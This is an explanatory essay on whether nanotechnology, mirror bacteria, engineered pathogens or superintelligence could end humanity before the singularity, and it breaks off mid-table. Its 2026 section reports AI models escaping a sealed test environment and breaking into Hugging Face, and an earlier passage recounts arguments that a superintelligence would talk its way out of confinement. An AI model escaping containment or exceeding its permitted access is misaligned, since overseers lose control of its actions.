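# Could advanced technology destroy humanity before the singularity brings its benefits?

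## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technology to change faster than people can predict or control. Its expected cause is superintelligence, a system that far surpasses the best humans at almost every intellectual task. People who expect the singularity usually expect it to bring benefits such as cures for most diseases, much longer lives, cheap energy, and more wealth than any society has known.

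One argument against counting on the singularity's benefits is that the inventions leading up to it, and the superintelligence that would bring it about, could also kill everyone or wreck the biosphere (all living things on Earth and the environment that sustains them). If that happens first, the benefits never come. The argument requires only that such a disaster could come first and that nobody could repair the damage, not that it is likely. Whether those two conditions hold depends a good deal on how the terms are defined.

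### Three meanings of "singularity"

Writers use the word "singularity" for at least three ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out in 2007 that these ideas are not very compatible.

One meaning of "singularity" is the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would design better machines than people can, those would design better ones still, and capability would rise ever faster. Whether this happens depends on *r*, the average number of further improvements of the same size that each improvement makes possible. If *r* is above 1, progress compounds. If *r* is 0.5, one breakthrough leads to half a breakthrough, then a quarter, and so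 on, which adds up to just one more breakthrough. Good's reasoning alone does not show whether *r* is above 1.

Another meaning of "singularity" is a limit on prediction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, whereas humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those experiments faster still would leave people about as poorly placed to foresee events as animals are now. Vinge allowed for several routes to such minds (computers, networks, close links between people and computers, biological enhancement), but he insisted that they had to be superhuman. Otherwise, he thought, there would only be a glut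 of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

The third idea, accelerating change, belongs to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicts dates by extending the curves of past technological progress into the future. Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Kurzweil's 2005 book put human-level AI at around 2029 and the merging of humans and computers at around 2045. Quiroz-Gutierrez also describes Kurzweil's singularity as a break after which progress becomes impossible to predict, which fits poorly with Kurzweil's use of extrapolation. Yudkowsky made this complaint, arguing that someone who can chart the curve past the arrival of superhuman machines has given up Vinge's claim that nobody can see beyond that point.

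The difference affects how reassuring the promised benefits are. In Kurzweil's account, the benefits lie further along a known curve of technological progress, and the dangers lie on the same curve. In Vinge's, confidence in the benefits is as unfounded as confidence in doom. In Good's, nearly everything depends on whether people can control one kind of machine. The definition in the opening sentence combines Good's cause with Vinge's effect.

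### What would count as destroying humanity?

Philosophers discuss this question under the heading of existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom did not count a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

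Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, people live on but permanently lose the chance to become "posthuman", meaning to develop capacities far beyond those of present humans. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it realises only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then changes gradually and irrevocably until the things people value have vanished or nearly vanished. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) revised the four classes to human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. The benchmark in that paper is "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

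So human extinction, the destruction of the biosphere and the permanent loss of potential are different events:

- Human extinction could leave the biosphere almost untouched. A virus that killed only people would do it.
- The destruction of the biosphere would kill people too, for as long as they have nowhere else to live. It would also remove the species from which another intelligence might one day evolve; Bostrom notes that this prospect already dims if a catastrophe takes the great apes along with us. Lesser damage does not qualify. In the 2002 paper Bostrom classed threats to biodiversity as endurable. What he did count was self-copying machines that eat the biosphere, poison it, burn it or block out its sunlight.
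- A permanent loss of potential needs no deaths at all. A stable world regime that blocked all further technological change for good would be enough.

If humanity stayed near its present level forever and never reached the singularity or anything comparable, Bostrom would count this as an existential catastrophe. Too much caution, as well as too little, could therefore cause one in principle.

The wording has a second oddity. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, not the species *Homo sapiens*, because he sees no reason why our descendants should have to remain the same biological species. But a superintelligent machine that killed every human would also be intelligent and from Earth. Taken literally, the definition would make this an existential catastrophe only if the machine's own future were undesirable. Bostrom probably did not mean this, since his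 2002 list of bangs includes a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind. We can avoid the problem by defining an existential risk as a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

### The argument step by step

With those terms in hand, the argument has four premises:

1. Advancing technology increases the power to destroy.
2. The power to destroy humanity or the biosphere may arrive before adequate protection against it.
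3. Such a catastrophe cannot be undone.
4. The largest benefits of technology require that humanity survive to receive them.

It follows that nobody should take the benefits of the singularity for granted, however large they would be and however fast technology is moving.

The evidence for the growth of destructive power is historical. Bostrom argues that, apart from very rare asteroid or comet impacts, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century. He considers the first atomic bomb test the first man-made existential risk, because some people at the time worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it because people have to act on the probabilities they can assign at the time. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, which is decent evidence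 that they will not destroy us in the next hundred, but it has no such record with man-made hazards.

Technology also increases the power to protect, which is why the argument needs the premise about timing. Bostrom grants that genetic medicine will bring better cures and vaccines, but argues that nothing guarantees defence will keep pace with offence. For self-replicating machines, he expects a "period of vulnerability" when the weapon exists but the defence does not. Most of the disagreement is about this premise. The word "may" makes it easy to accept, but also limits the conclusion to "the benefits are not assured". Showing that they are unlikely would require an estimate of probabilities.

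An existential catastrophe is, by definition, one that cannot be undone. In practice, this means people cannot learn to prevent extinction by trial and error, which is how Bostrom observes they learned to handle epidemics, wars and industrial accidents over many repetitions.

The premise about survival seems obviously true, and its force comes from the number of future lives at stake. Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. That would allow 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of ordinary length, even without settling space. On these assumptions, almost all the benefits technology could ever bring would go to people who do not yet exist. Someone who gives no weight to future people will find the premise much less compelling, though they still have a stake in their own survival.

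### Before the singularity, or during it?

Two different claims hide in the phrase "before the singularity brings its benefits".

In one version of the argument, people destroy humanity before any superhuman intelligence exists, using tools they understand, such as nuclear arsenals, an engineered virus, or perhaps machines that copy themselves. In the other, the singularity is already under way and causes the catastrophe. Bostrom gives the example of someone who asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

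The two risks compound. Let *q* be the chance of catastrophe before the singularity, and *r* the chance of catastrophe during it if humanity gets that far. The chance of surviving both is (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). If each risk were 10%, for illustration, that chance would be 81%. But policies that reduce one risk can increase the other, because a trustworthy superintelligence might protect people against viruses and bombs, while one built in a hurry might kill them. A borderline case is an AI system well short of superintelligence that helps a small group design a virus. That danger counts as one from before the singularity, even though AI is part of the cause.

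The claim that humanity might perish before the benefits arrive makes sense only for benefits that depend on intelligence greater than human. Technology has already brought others, such as vaccines and cheap solar panels, and AI systems were doing useful work well before anyone could call them superhuman. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in a 2025 essay called "The Gentle Singularity" that the singularity would unfold gradually, with each new capability soon becoming routine. If he is right, a catastrophe partway through would cut off its benefits after the first few had arrived. The argument would still apply, because most of the value would still lie ahead.

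### How the argument took shape

The idea of a singularity is slightly older than the worry about surviving it. Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in the 1950s in which his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, said that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Vinge thought that von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect.

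Good added the superhuman machine to the argument in 1965. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often drop that condition when they quote him. Vinge complained that Good had not followed the idea through. He argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

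K. Eric Drexler had raised another concern in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines built molecule by molecule, some of which might copy themselves out of the material around them. Drexler also expected superhuman intelligence, and he thought that rules or physical confinement could make it safe to use. Vinge disagreed. He argued that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out, and that a machine with rules strict enough to be safe would lose to competitors without them. Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result, and added that it might not be the scariest. He also believed that competition made the singularity inevitable if it was possible, so he hoped that people could at least choose good starting conditions.

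In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy brought these dangers to a wide public in a magazine essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He treated genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics as a single problem because the products of all three might reproduce themselves, and he proposed giving up the most dangerous research. Two years later Bostrom put engineered viruses, nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence into one general category, so that people could compare and rank them.

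### The claims of 2026 that the singularity has begun

Until recently, these discussions placed the singularity in the future. On 25 July 2026, Altman told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and said he expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world" (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*). Given his 2025 essay, he seems to mean that a gradual transformation has started, with people still in charge and daily life still looking normal.

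Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and now runs a rival developer, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances, including the break-in, but did not define the term. He used it again in posts on 22 November, if the news item reposted on a web forum in *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026) is accurate. One of those posts hailed a claimed improvement in the safety of self-driving software, and another announced that "unequivocal super intelligence" had arrived. It is hard to find a single meaning of the word that fits both.

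Riemer and Peter, who write for the University of Sydney, reject Altman's claim. So does Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Jackson accepts that escaping from a test environment is part of what a singularity would involve, but he thinks the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. He saw neither, because the models were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI was able to shut them down. This is a fair objection to using the break-in as proof, but it is a weaker objection to Altman's gradual version, which doesn't require machines to break free.

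Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, makes the claim most carefully in *Import AI 480*, an issue of his newsletter. He defines the singularity as the period when scientific and technological progress moves faster than humans can make sense of it. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, Clark said that convincing evidence of its beginning had appeared during 2026. He pointed to test results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the best score had risen from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7%. On 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, and its score rose during marking because the experts who set the problems kept finding mistakes in their own answers.

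Clark has a commercial interest in the subject, and he told his readers that he is both a narrator of these events and an agent in them. His definition is also weaker than Vinge's, because it requires only that people fall behind in understanding, not that they lose control. Clark ends the same lecture with a plea to pace the technology, which assumes that people still can. The physics result fits his definition fairly well, since the machine was ahead of the people checking it. But if the singularity began in 2026 in Clark's sense, it began while the older dangers were still in place, and an engineered virus would be as deadly after that date as before it.

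## Could self-replicating machines consume the biosphere?

The idea that machines could consume the biosphere comes from molecular nanotechnology, a proposed form of manufacturing in which machines about the size of large molecules build objects by bringing reactive molecules together in exact positions. Drexler called such a machine an assembler. If an assembler could build almost anything, it could build another assembler. It would then be a replicator, a machine or organism that makes copies of itself from materials around it.

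In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat anything organic might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the gray goo problem, although the replicators need be neither gray nor gooey. Drexler meant that something could outcompete all other life and still be worth less than a single species of crabgrass. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces similar worries to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Drexler's book gave gray goo only two paragraphs and a footnote, according to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, but popular outlets such as *Omni* magazine soon spread the idea.

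### Accident or attack?

In his 2002 list of ways that intelligent life might suddenly die out, Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war, a badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered virus. He ranked accidental gray goo sixth. He offered the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim.

Bostrom put deliberate misuse first because a destructive replicator looks considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it. He expected a period of vulnerability for the same reason. Governments would also find the technology hard to control, since it needs neither rare isotopes nor large, conspicuous factories. A defence good enough to stop terrorists might still not prevent a war between states. If each state gains by arming faster than its rival, and by striking first in a crisis, an arms race could lead to a war that kills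 everyone.

Accidents worried Bostrom less because engineers have several ways to prevent them. They can avoid self-replication altogether, keep replicators in sealed environments, make them depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, or design them so that almost any mutation stops them working. But he doubted that the risks of accident and attack would stay separate, because an army might deploy replicators without these safeguards, just as the nuclear powers keep missiles on alert despite the risk of launching them by mistake.

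### How fast could replicators multiply?

Suppose that one replicator weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kg, about as much as a bacterium. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated that all living things together contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg. The number of doublings that takes the replicators from the first weight to the second is

log₂(5.5 × 10¹⁴ / 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 98.8

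or 99 in round numbers. At 1,000 seconds per doubling, this takes about 27 hours. At 100 hours per doubling, it takes a little over 13 months. The faster rate comes from Drexler, who calculated that a molecular manufacturing system could produce its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. The fastest bacteria divide about as quickly.

The result hardly depends on how much life there is. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet* notes that the estimate for bacteria could be off by a factor of about nine. But plants hold nearly 80% of the carbon, so even an error that large would add fewer than two doublings. The growth would also be very hard to notice for most of that time. After 50 doublings, or 14 hours at the faster rate, the replicators together would weigh about 1 kg. Nine doublings before the end, they would weigh only about 0.2% as much as the carbon in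 living things.

By the same calculation, the descendants of one bacterium dividing every 1,000 seconds would contain as much carbon as all living things in just over a day. This has not happened in billions of years because bacteria run out of food or spread into places where they cannot grow, so the calculation is not a forecast. Gray goo would need a replicator that can eat nearly everything, live nearly everywhere and keep copying itself at the same rate until it had consumed the biosphere.

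### What would slow them down?

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Robert Freitas (2000), then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, used the term "global ecophagy" for the conversion of the biosphere into replicators. He estimated that the smallest machine able to do this would need about 70 million atoms and take at least about 100 seconds to copy itself. With no other limits, its descendants could convert the biosphere in about 10⁴ seconds, or under three hours.

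Travel time is one limit on how fast replicators could spread. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point. With 10,000 evenly spread starting points, they would need only six hours, and with a million, 40 minutes. Distance therefore gives some protection against a laboratory accident but very little against a planned attack.

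Shortages of materials or energy could also limit replication. Living things would supply a replicator with both carbon and energy, whereas ordinary rock contains little of either in usable form. But the designs of the time also needed sulphur, which is scarce in both living things and the Earth's crust, and waiting for enough of it could slow copying by a factor of up to 41. A different design might need less. Diamond-like machines also store more chemical energy than the plants and animals they would be made from, so this biomass might not supply enough energy to turn all of its carbon into replicators. The organisms would still die, and the leftover carbon might escape as carbon dioxide.

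Waste heat is a tighter limit. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of replicator would release about 100 megajoules (MJ). The Earth sheds heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it gets hotter. For any given temperature, then, there is a shortest possible time for the last doubling, in which the replicators eat the remaining half of the biosphere:

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

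Here E is the heat released in that doubling (about 5 × 10²³ joules), R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well its surface radiates, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, T is the surface temperature in kelvins, and P is the power arriving as sunlight. The expression in brackets is the planet's spare capacity to lose heat. Freitas's results include these, converted to everyday units:

| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
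|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (about 4 °C of warming in his simplified model) | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47 °C | 7 weeks | 1 hour |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Drexler thought an energy use of 0.1 MJ per kilogram was possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. Freitas expected early machines to be no more efficient than natural enzymes, and plants use about 38 MJ to fix each kilogram of carbon.

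If the replicators copy themselves every 100 seconds and keep the Earth at 27 °C, they reach the heat limit after converting only 0.001% of the biosphere, and the last 17 doublings take about seven months. The doubling calculation is therefore roughly right for the early growth but badly underestimates how long the rest takes.

Replicators could not consume the biosphere quickly without giving off detectable heat. Freitas concluded that consumption slow enough to add only 4 °C of warming would take about 20 months, and that anything faster would be detectable sooner. The 20 months seems to cover only the last doubling, and by his own rule the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long, which would make it more than three years. Replicators would also have to outpace plant regrowth, which he estimated would require removing somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of the biosphere each year.

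Freitas also described a much less reassuring scenario, in which "gray dust" floats in the air, builds copies of itself from atmospheric gases and runs on sunlight. It would not need to consume living things, but it would kill them by blocking the light. Ignoring the time needed to spread around the world, he calculated that a single speck could multiply enough to cover the sky in two days. If instruments first detected the dust at 1% of full coverage, people would have about 3.5 hours to respond. More sensitive dust monitors might give more warning. He proposed removing the dust with tiny flying machines carrying nets, with 88 kg of them released from each of a million sites.

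Freitas thought that vigilant monitoring would give early warning in every scenario he examined. Even if he is right, a warning helps only if defences are ready, and the ones he proposed require nanotechnology about as advanced as the attacker's. Freitas and Merkle later wrote that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. People would also starve or overheat long before the whole biosphere was consumed, so defenders would have less time than total conversion would take. Freitas did not consider the problem solved, and he called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life as non-biological hardware, constant infrared satellite surveillance of the Earth's surface, and a long-term research programme on defences.

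### Is such a machine possible?

All these figures apply only if someone can build an assembler. The best-known critic of that idea was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In 2001 Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit in the space available and atoms would stick to them.

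Drexler answered in an open letter, and *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange that followed. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, and the atoms would stay attached to their neighbours during the reaction. Enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that assemble proteins) already do precise chemistry without fingers.

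Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. If Drexler's machines worked without water, he said, they would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries. Drexler answered that his machines would contain no enzymes. Computer-controlled conveyors and arms would bring molecules together in the right positions and keep them away from everything else, which would prevent most unwanted reactions.

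Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He argued that controlling the reaction would take something very like an enzyme, which would need a liquid to work in. He suspected that a robot arm could reliably perform only "a very, very short list" of reactions. He ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children with a monster that could never exist.

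Neither man settled the matter. Smalley gave good reasons to expect the chemistry to be hard but did not show that it was impossible, and Drexler was right that his proposal did not involve fingers. Drexler had calculations but no working machine. Bacteria already copy themselves with molecular machinery, so the dispute is about whether dry, diamond-like machines could be built to do what bacteria cannot. If Smalley was right, an artificial replicator would have to work in water and would share many of the weaknesses of living cells.

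### Factories that cannot escape

The following year, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that nobody needed free-living replicators. The press notice for the paper, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), presented this as an admission by the man who had started the scare, though it added that runaway replicators remained possible in theory. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) said the message was instead that systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture. He complained that the fear of gray goo had distracted people from more serious questions, such as competition between states.

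The alternative is a factory in which tiny specialised machines make small parts and larger machines join them together. The factory could make the parts for another factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but the individual machines could not gather their own materials and energy or copy themselves. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) wrote that a machine taken out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket. He thought the main danger was what people would choose to make, including large quantities of cheap weapons.

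This is a strong argument against gray goo as an industrial accident. If the dangerous design is also the harder and less efficient one, a manufacturer has no reason to build it, though an attacker might. Jacobstein accepted that a determined and sophisticated group could, with considerable difficulty, engineer replicators able to spread in nature. That supports Bostrom's ranking of misuse well above accident.

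The guidelines Jacobstein was revising began at a 1999 workshop organised by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. The participants took as their model the rules that biologists had adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Version 3.7, from 2000, ruled out artificial replicators that could copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It also recommended several safeguards:

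- Replicators should depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that is absent from nature.
- They should copy themselves only while receiving a broadcast signal.
- Their stored blueprints should be encrypted so that any copying error scrambles the whole design, which would keep them from evolving.
- They should have built-in expiry dates and leave records of their copying.

These measures would make an accident much less likely, but they bind only people who agree to follow them. The participants did not endorse a treaty, partly because a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. Jacobstein admitted a capable adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls, and thought active monitoring and an "immune system" of defensive machines might be necessary.

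### How close is molecular manufacturing?

In 2006 Jacobstein wrote that productive nanosystems (programmable molecular machines that make useful things) might take more than a decade to develop and mature. Twenty years later, nobody has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose molecular factory, let alone a replicator that can copy itself using material from the biosphere. Researchers can move single atoms with the tip of a scanning probe microscope and fold DNA into designed shapes. In 2003 Drexler described scanning probes and self-assembling molecules as possible starting points for a long engineering project, most of which remains to be done.

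The lack of progress makes gray goo unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the next few years, unless something greatly speeds up the engineering. It does not show that Smalley was right, because the belief that the goal was infeasible may itself have slowed the work, as Drexler argued it had in the United States. Unlike gray goo, living replicators already exist and feed on the biosphere, and biologists can already alter them. A proposed bacterium built from mirror-image molecules might spread in much the way Drexler feared, without anyone having to solve the problem of dry chemistry.

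## Could engineered organisms end humanity or the biosphere?

Two very different kinds of engineered organism could threaten humanity. A mirror bacterium would be a new form of life that natural defences might fail to recognise. An engineered pathogen would be a modified version of an existing one, such as an influenza virus. Either could cause mass casualties, but human extinction would take much more than that. Only mirror bacteria might also threaten much of the biosphere.

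### What is a mirror bacterium?

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known life makes its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. An ordinary bacterium cannot evolve into a mirror one, because evolution works in small steps and all the molecules would have to change at once.

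Chemists are interested in mirror molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, which could make drugs last longer. Some of these molecules are hard to make in bulk, so some researchers proposed growing them in mirror cells. According to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*, nobody has reported a mirror organism that reproduces. Chemists can already make some large mirror proteins and long strands of mirror DNA, but nobody has assembled a living cell, mirror or ordinary, from non-living parts.

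In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues judged that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away. Experts convened by the British government in January 2025 broadly thought it was at least decades away, though they could not rule out a breakthrough (Government Office for Science, *Mirror life*, 2025).

### Why might immune systems fail?

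The immune system recognises bacteria mostly by the shapes of their molecules. A receptor on an immune cell fits a piece of the bacterium as a glove fits a hand, and would not fit a mirror-image piece. Later steps also depend on shape. Immune cells normally swallow a bacterium, cut its proteins into fragments and display these to other cells, which help start antibody production. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted the cutting and did not reliably lead to antibodies.

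Some defences would still work. The anthrax bacterium has a capsule built from a mirror-image amino acid, and Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, note that a vaccine based on this material produced antibodies. They conclude that mammals would not be completely defenceless, but say they would not want to rely on this kind of response for survival. Immune cells also use reactive forms of oxygen to attack whatever they have swallowed, and these damage molecules of either handedness.

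How much these defences would help depends on whether the parts of the immune system work in parallel, so that intact ones can partly make up for the others, or in sequence, so that one broken step can disable the whole chain. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, look for evidence in two kinds of inherited disorder, each of which disables one part of the immune system. Both kill 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables. Cooper and Sweere admit that the comparison is imperfect. These patients die of ordinary pathogens, which are well adapted to growing in human bodies, and mirror bacteria would lack working versions of many of those adaptations.

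*Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes* takes this point much further, arguing that mirror microbes would at most be commensals, organisms that live in a host without harming it. The body binds iron, zinc and other essential metals in chiral molecules, from which a mirror microbe could not easily extract them, and ordinary microbes would compete with it for everything else. Adamala and colleagues, however, think that mirror bacteria could enter the body without special adaptations for invading it, because bacteria regularly leak in through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. The immune system usually clears these bacteria, but a mirror strain that it failed to clear might kill the host by sheer numbers, even if it grew slowly.

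This does not fully answer the objection about metals. Biologists could investigate it without making a mirror bacterium. Cooper and Sweere suggest growing ordinary bacteria on mirror-image nutrients, which is the same problem in reverse, to learn how mirror bacteria would manage on ordinary nutrients. For now, it seems fair to conclude, as the British experts did, that nobody knows whether the advantage of evading immunity would outweigh the reduced ability to cause disease.

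### Could mirror bacteria spread in the wild?

Outside a host, mirror bacteria would have two large advantages. The most common killers of bacteria are viruses called bacteriophages, which could not reproduce in mirror bacteria because mirror bacteria could not read their genes. Single-celled predators might swallow mirror bacteria but would struggle to digest them.

Mirror bacteria would be at a disadvantage in finding food, because mirror sugars are rare in nature. They would at first depend mainly on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol and many fatty acids. Cooper and Sweere expect this to slow their growth but not starve them. Their descendants might later evolve to eat more of what is around them, or someone might engineer them to do so.

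We can work out roughly when the advantages would win. Suppose that the ordinary bacteria in a pond have a steady population, so that their growth rate *g* equals their death rate. Let *p* be the part of the death rate that comes from phages, predators and other killers that depend on chirality, and let *a* be the rest, from causes such as cold or drying out. Then *g* = *a* + *p*. A mirror strain would escape *p*, but it would grow more slowly by some amount *h* because of its poorer diet. It would increase from small numbers if

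*g* − *h* > *a*, which is the same as *h* < *p*

If phages and predators caused half of all deaths, a mirror strain could spread even if it grew at just over half the speed of its competitors. If they caused no deaths, a mirror strain that grew even slightly slower than its competitors could not spread.

The main scientific dispute about mirror bacteria is over which of these cases is typical. Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues modelled competition between natural and mirror microbes in *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026). They found that mirror life might face severe limits, because it would have less to eat and established organisms would outcompete it. The first version of their abstract included the stronger claim that widespread establishment was "highly unlikely", but a later version omitted that sentence.

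Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026) replied in *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* that natural and mirror bacteria die at the same rate in many of the main text's models, which means *p* is zero. When the modellers added a predator that ate only natural bacteria, the mirror strain could invade. The modellers thought this applied mainly to degraded ecosystems or unusually strong predators, but Agashe and colleagues answered that phages, predators and rival microbes are often the main causes of bacterial death in surface waters, active soils and host tissues.

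Agashe and colleagues all helped write the technical report behind the original warning, so they are not neutral. But they are right that a model without chirality-dependent deaths cannot settle the question. The models do suggest that places with few phages and predators would resist invasion, and nobody has measured *h* for a real mirror bacterium.

Pla-Mauri and colleagues were also reassured that nobody has found an alternative form of life hidden among ordinary life. Agashe and colleagues consider this weak evidence, since evolution may have had no way to produce mirror life from existing life. Imperiale and Casadevall suggest that mirror life might already exist undetected, because biologists cannot grow an estimated 99% of microbes with current methods. They stress that they have no evidence that it exists, but if it does, the biosphere can probably cope with it.

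### How much would mirror bacteria destroy?

If a mirror bacterium established itself, animals, travellers and ocean currents could carry it around the world. Infected animals would add to the bacteria in soil and water, which would then infect more animals. Plants also detect bacteria by molecular shape. Jonathan Jones, a plant scientist who co-wrote the *Science* article, said in a statement from TSL, his research institute in England, that mirror bacteria would most likely go undetected by the immune receptors of crops and wild plants.

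Adamala and colleagues concluded that they could not rule out mirror bacteria causing "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans. The group of 38 included people who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had begun as sceptics. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless strong evidence of safety emerges. Tom Ellis, who works on synthetic genomes at Imperial College London, called the risks "very speculative" because the research is so far from producing anything dangerous (The Week, *Mirror bacteria could pose major health risks*). The group may not disagree with him much, because it also describes its analysis as uncertain and the technology as distant.

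Their conclusion makes mass casualties plausible if someone builds a hardy mirror bacterium and it escapes, but it does not show that humanity would die out. Some existing antibiotics would probably work on individual patients, and people might live behind filters and grow food in sealed buildings. Survivors would still be worse off than after an ordinary epidemic, because the bacteria would remain in the soil and water after the outbreak ended. Moving to a remote island would only delay exposure. No treatment could clear whole ecosystems, and the loss of many plant species would also threaten the food supply.

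The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports warnings from some people that mirror cells could "end all life on Earth", but that goes well beyond what the *Science* article claims. Mirror bacteria would harm animals and plants by growing inside them, but they would compete with most other microbes for nutrients, which is less likely to wipe those microbes out. They also wouldn't turn everything into copies of themselves, as gray goo would, because much of the biosphere would be poor food for them. The British experts thought a photosynthetic form was arguably the most serious threat, because it could live on sunlight instead of food from other organisms.

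Designers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient not found in nature, but this would not stop someone from deliberately building a strain without that dependence. The Foresight Institute's safeguards for nanotechnology have the same limitation.

### Why would a pandemic probably leave survivors?

Engineered pathogens are much closer to reality. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice reported that they had unintentionally made the mousepox virus deadlier. Their genetic change enabled it to kill mice that were naturally resistant to it, and many that had been vaccinated. A decade later, two laboratories produced forms of a highly lethal bird flu that could spread between mammals. Imperiale and Casadevall recall that this work started a long argument about such experiments. Both cases show that researchers can make a virus more dangerous than its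 natural form, at least in laboratory animals.

A pathogen far deadlier than those behind past pandemics could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. To cause extinction, it would have to reach almost everyone and kill almost everyone it reached. A standard model of epidemics gives the share of people *s* who never catch the disease:

*s* = e^(−R₀(1 − *s*))

Here R₀ is the number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. The model assumes that everyone mixes at random and that nobody changes their behaviour as the deaths mount. For a population of 8 billion it gives these results:

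| R₀ | Share who escape infection | Number of people |
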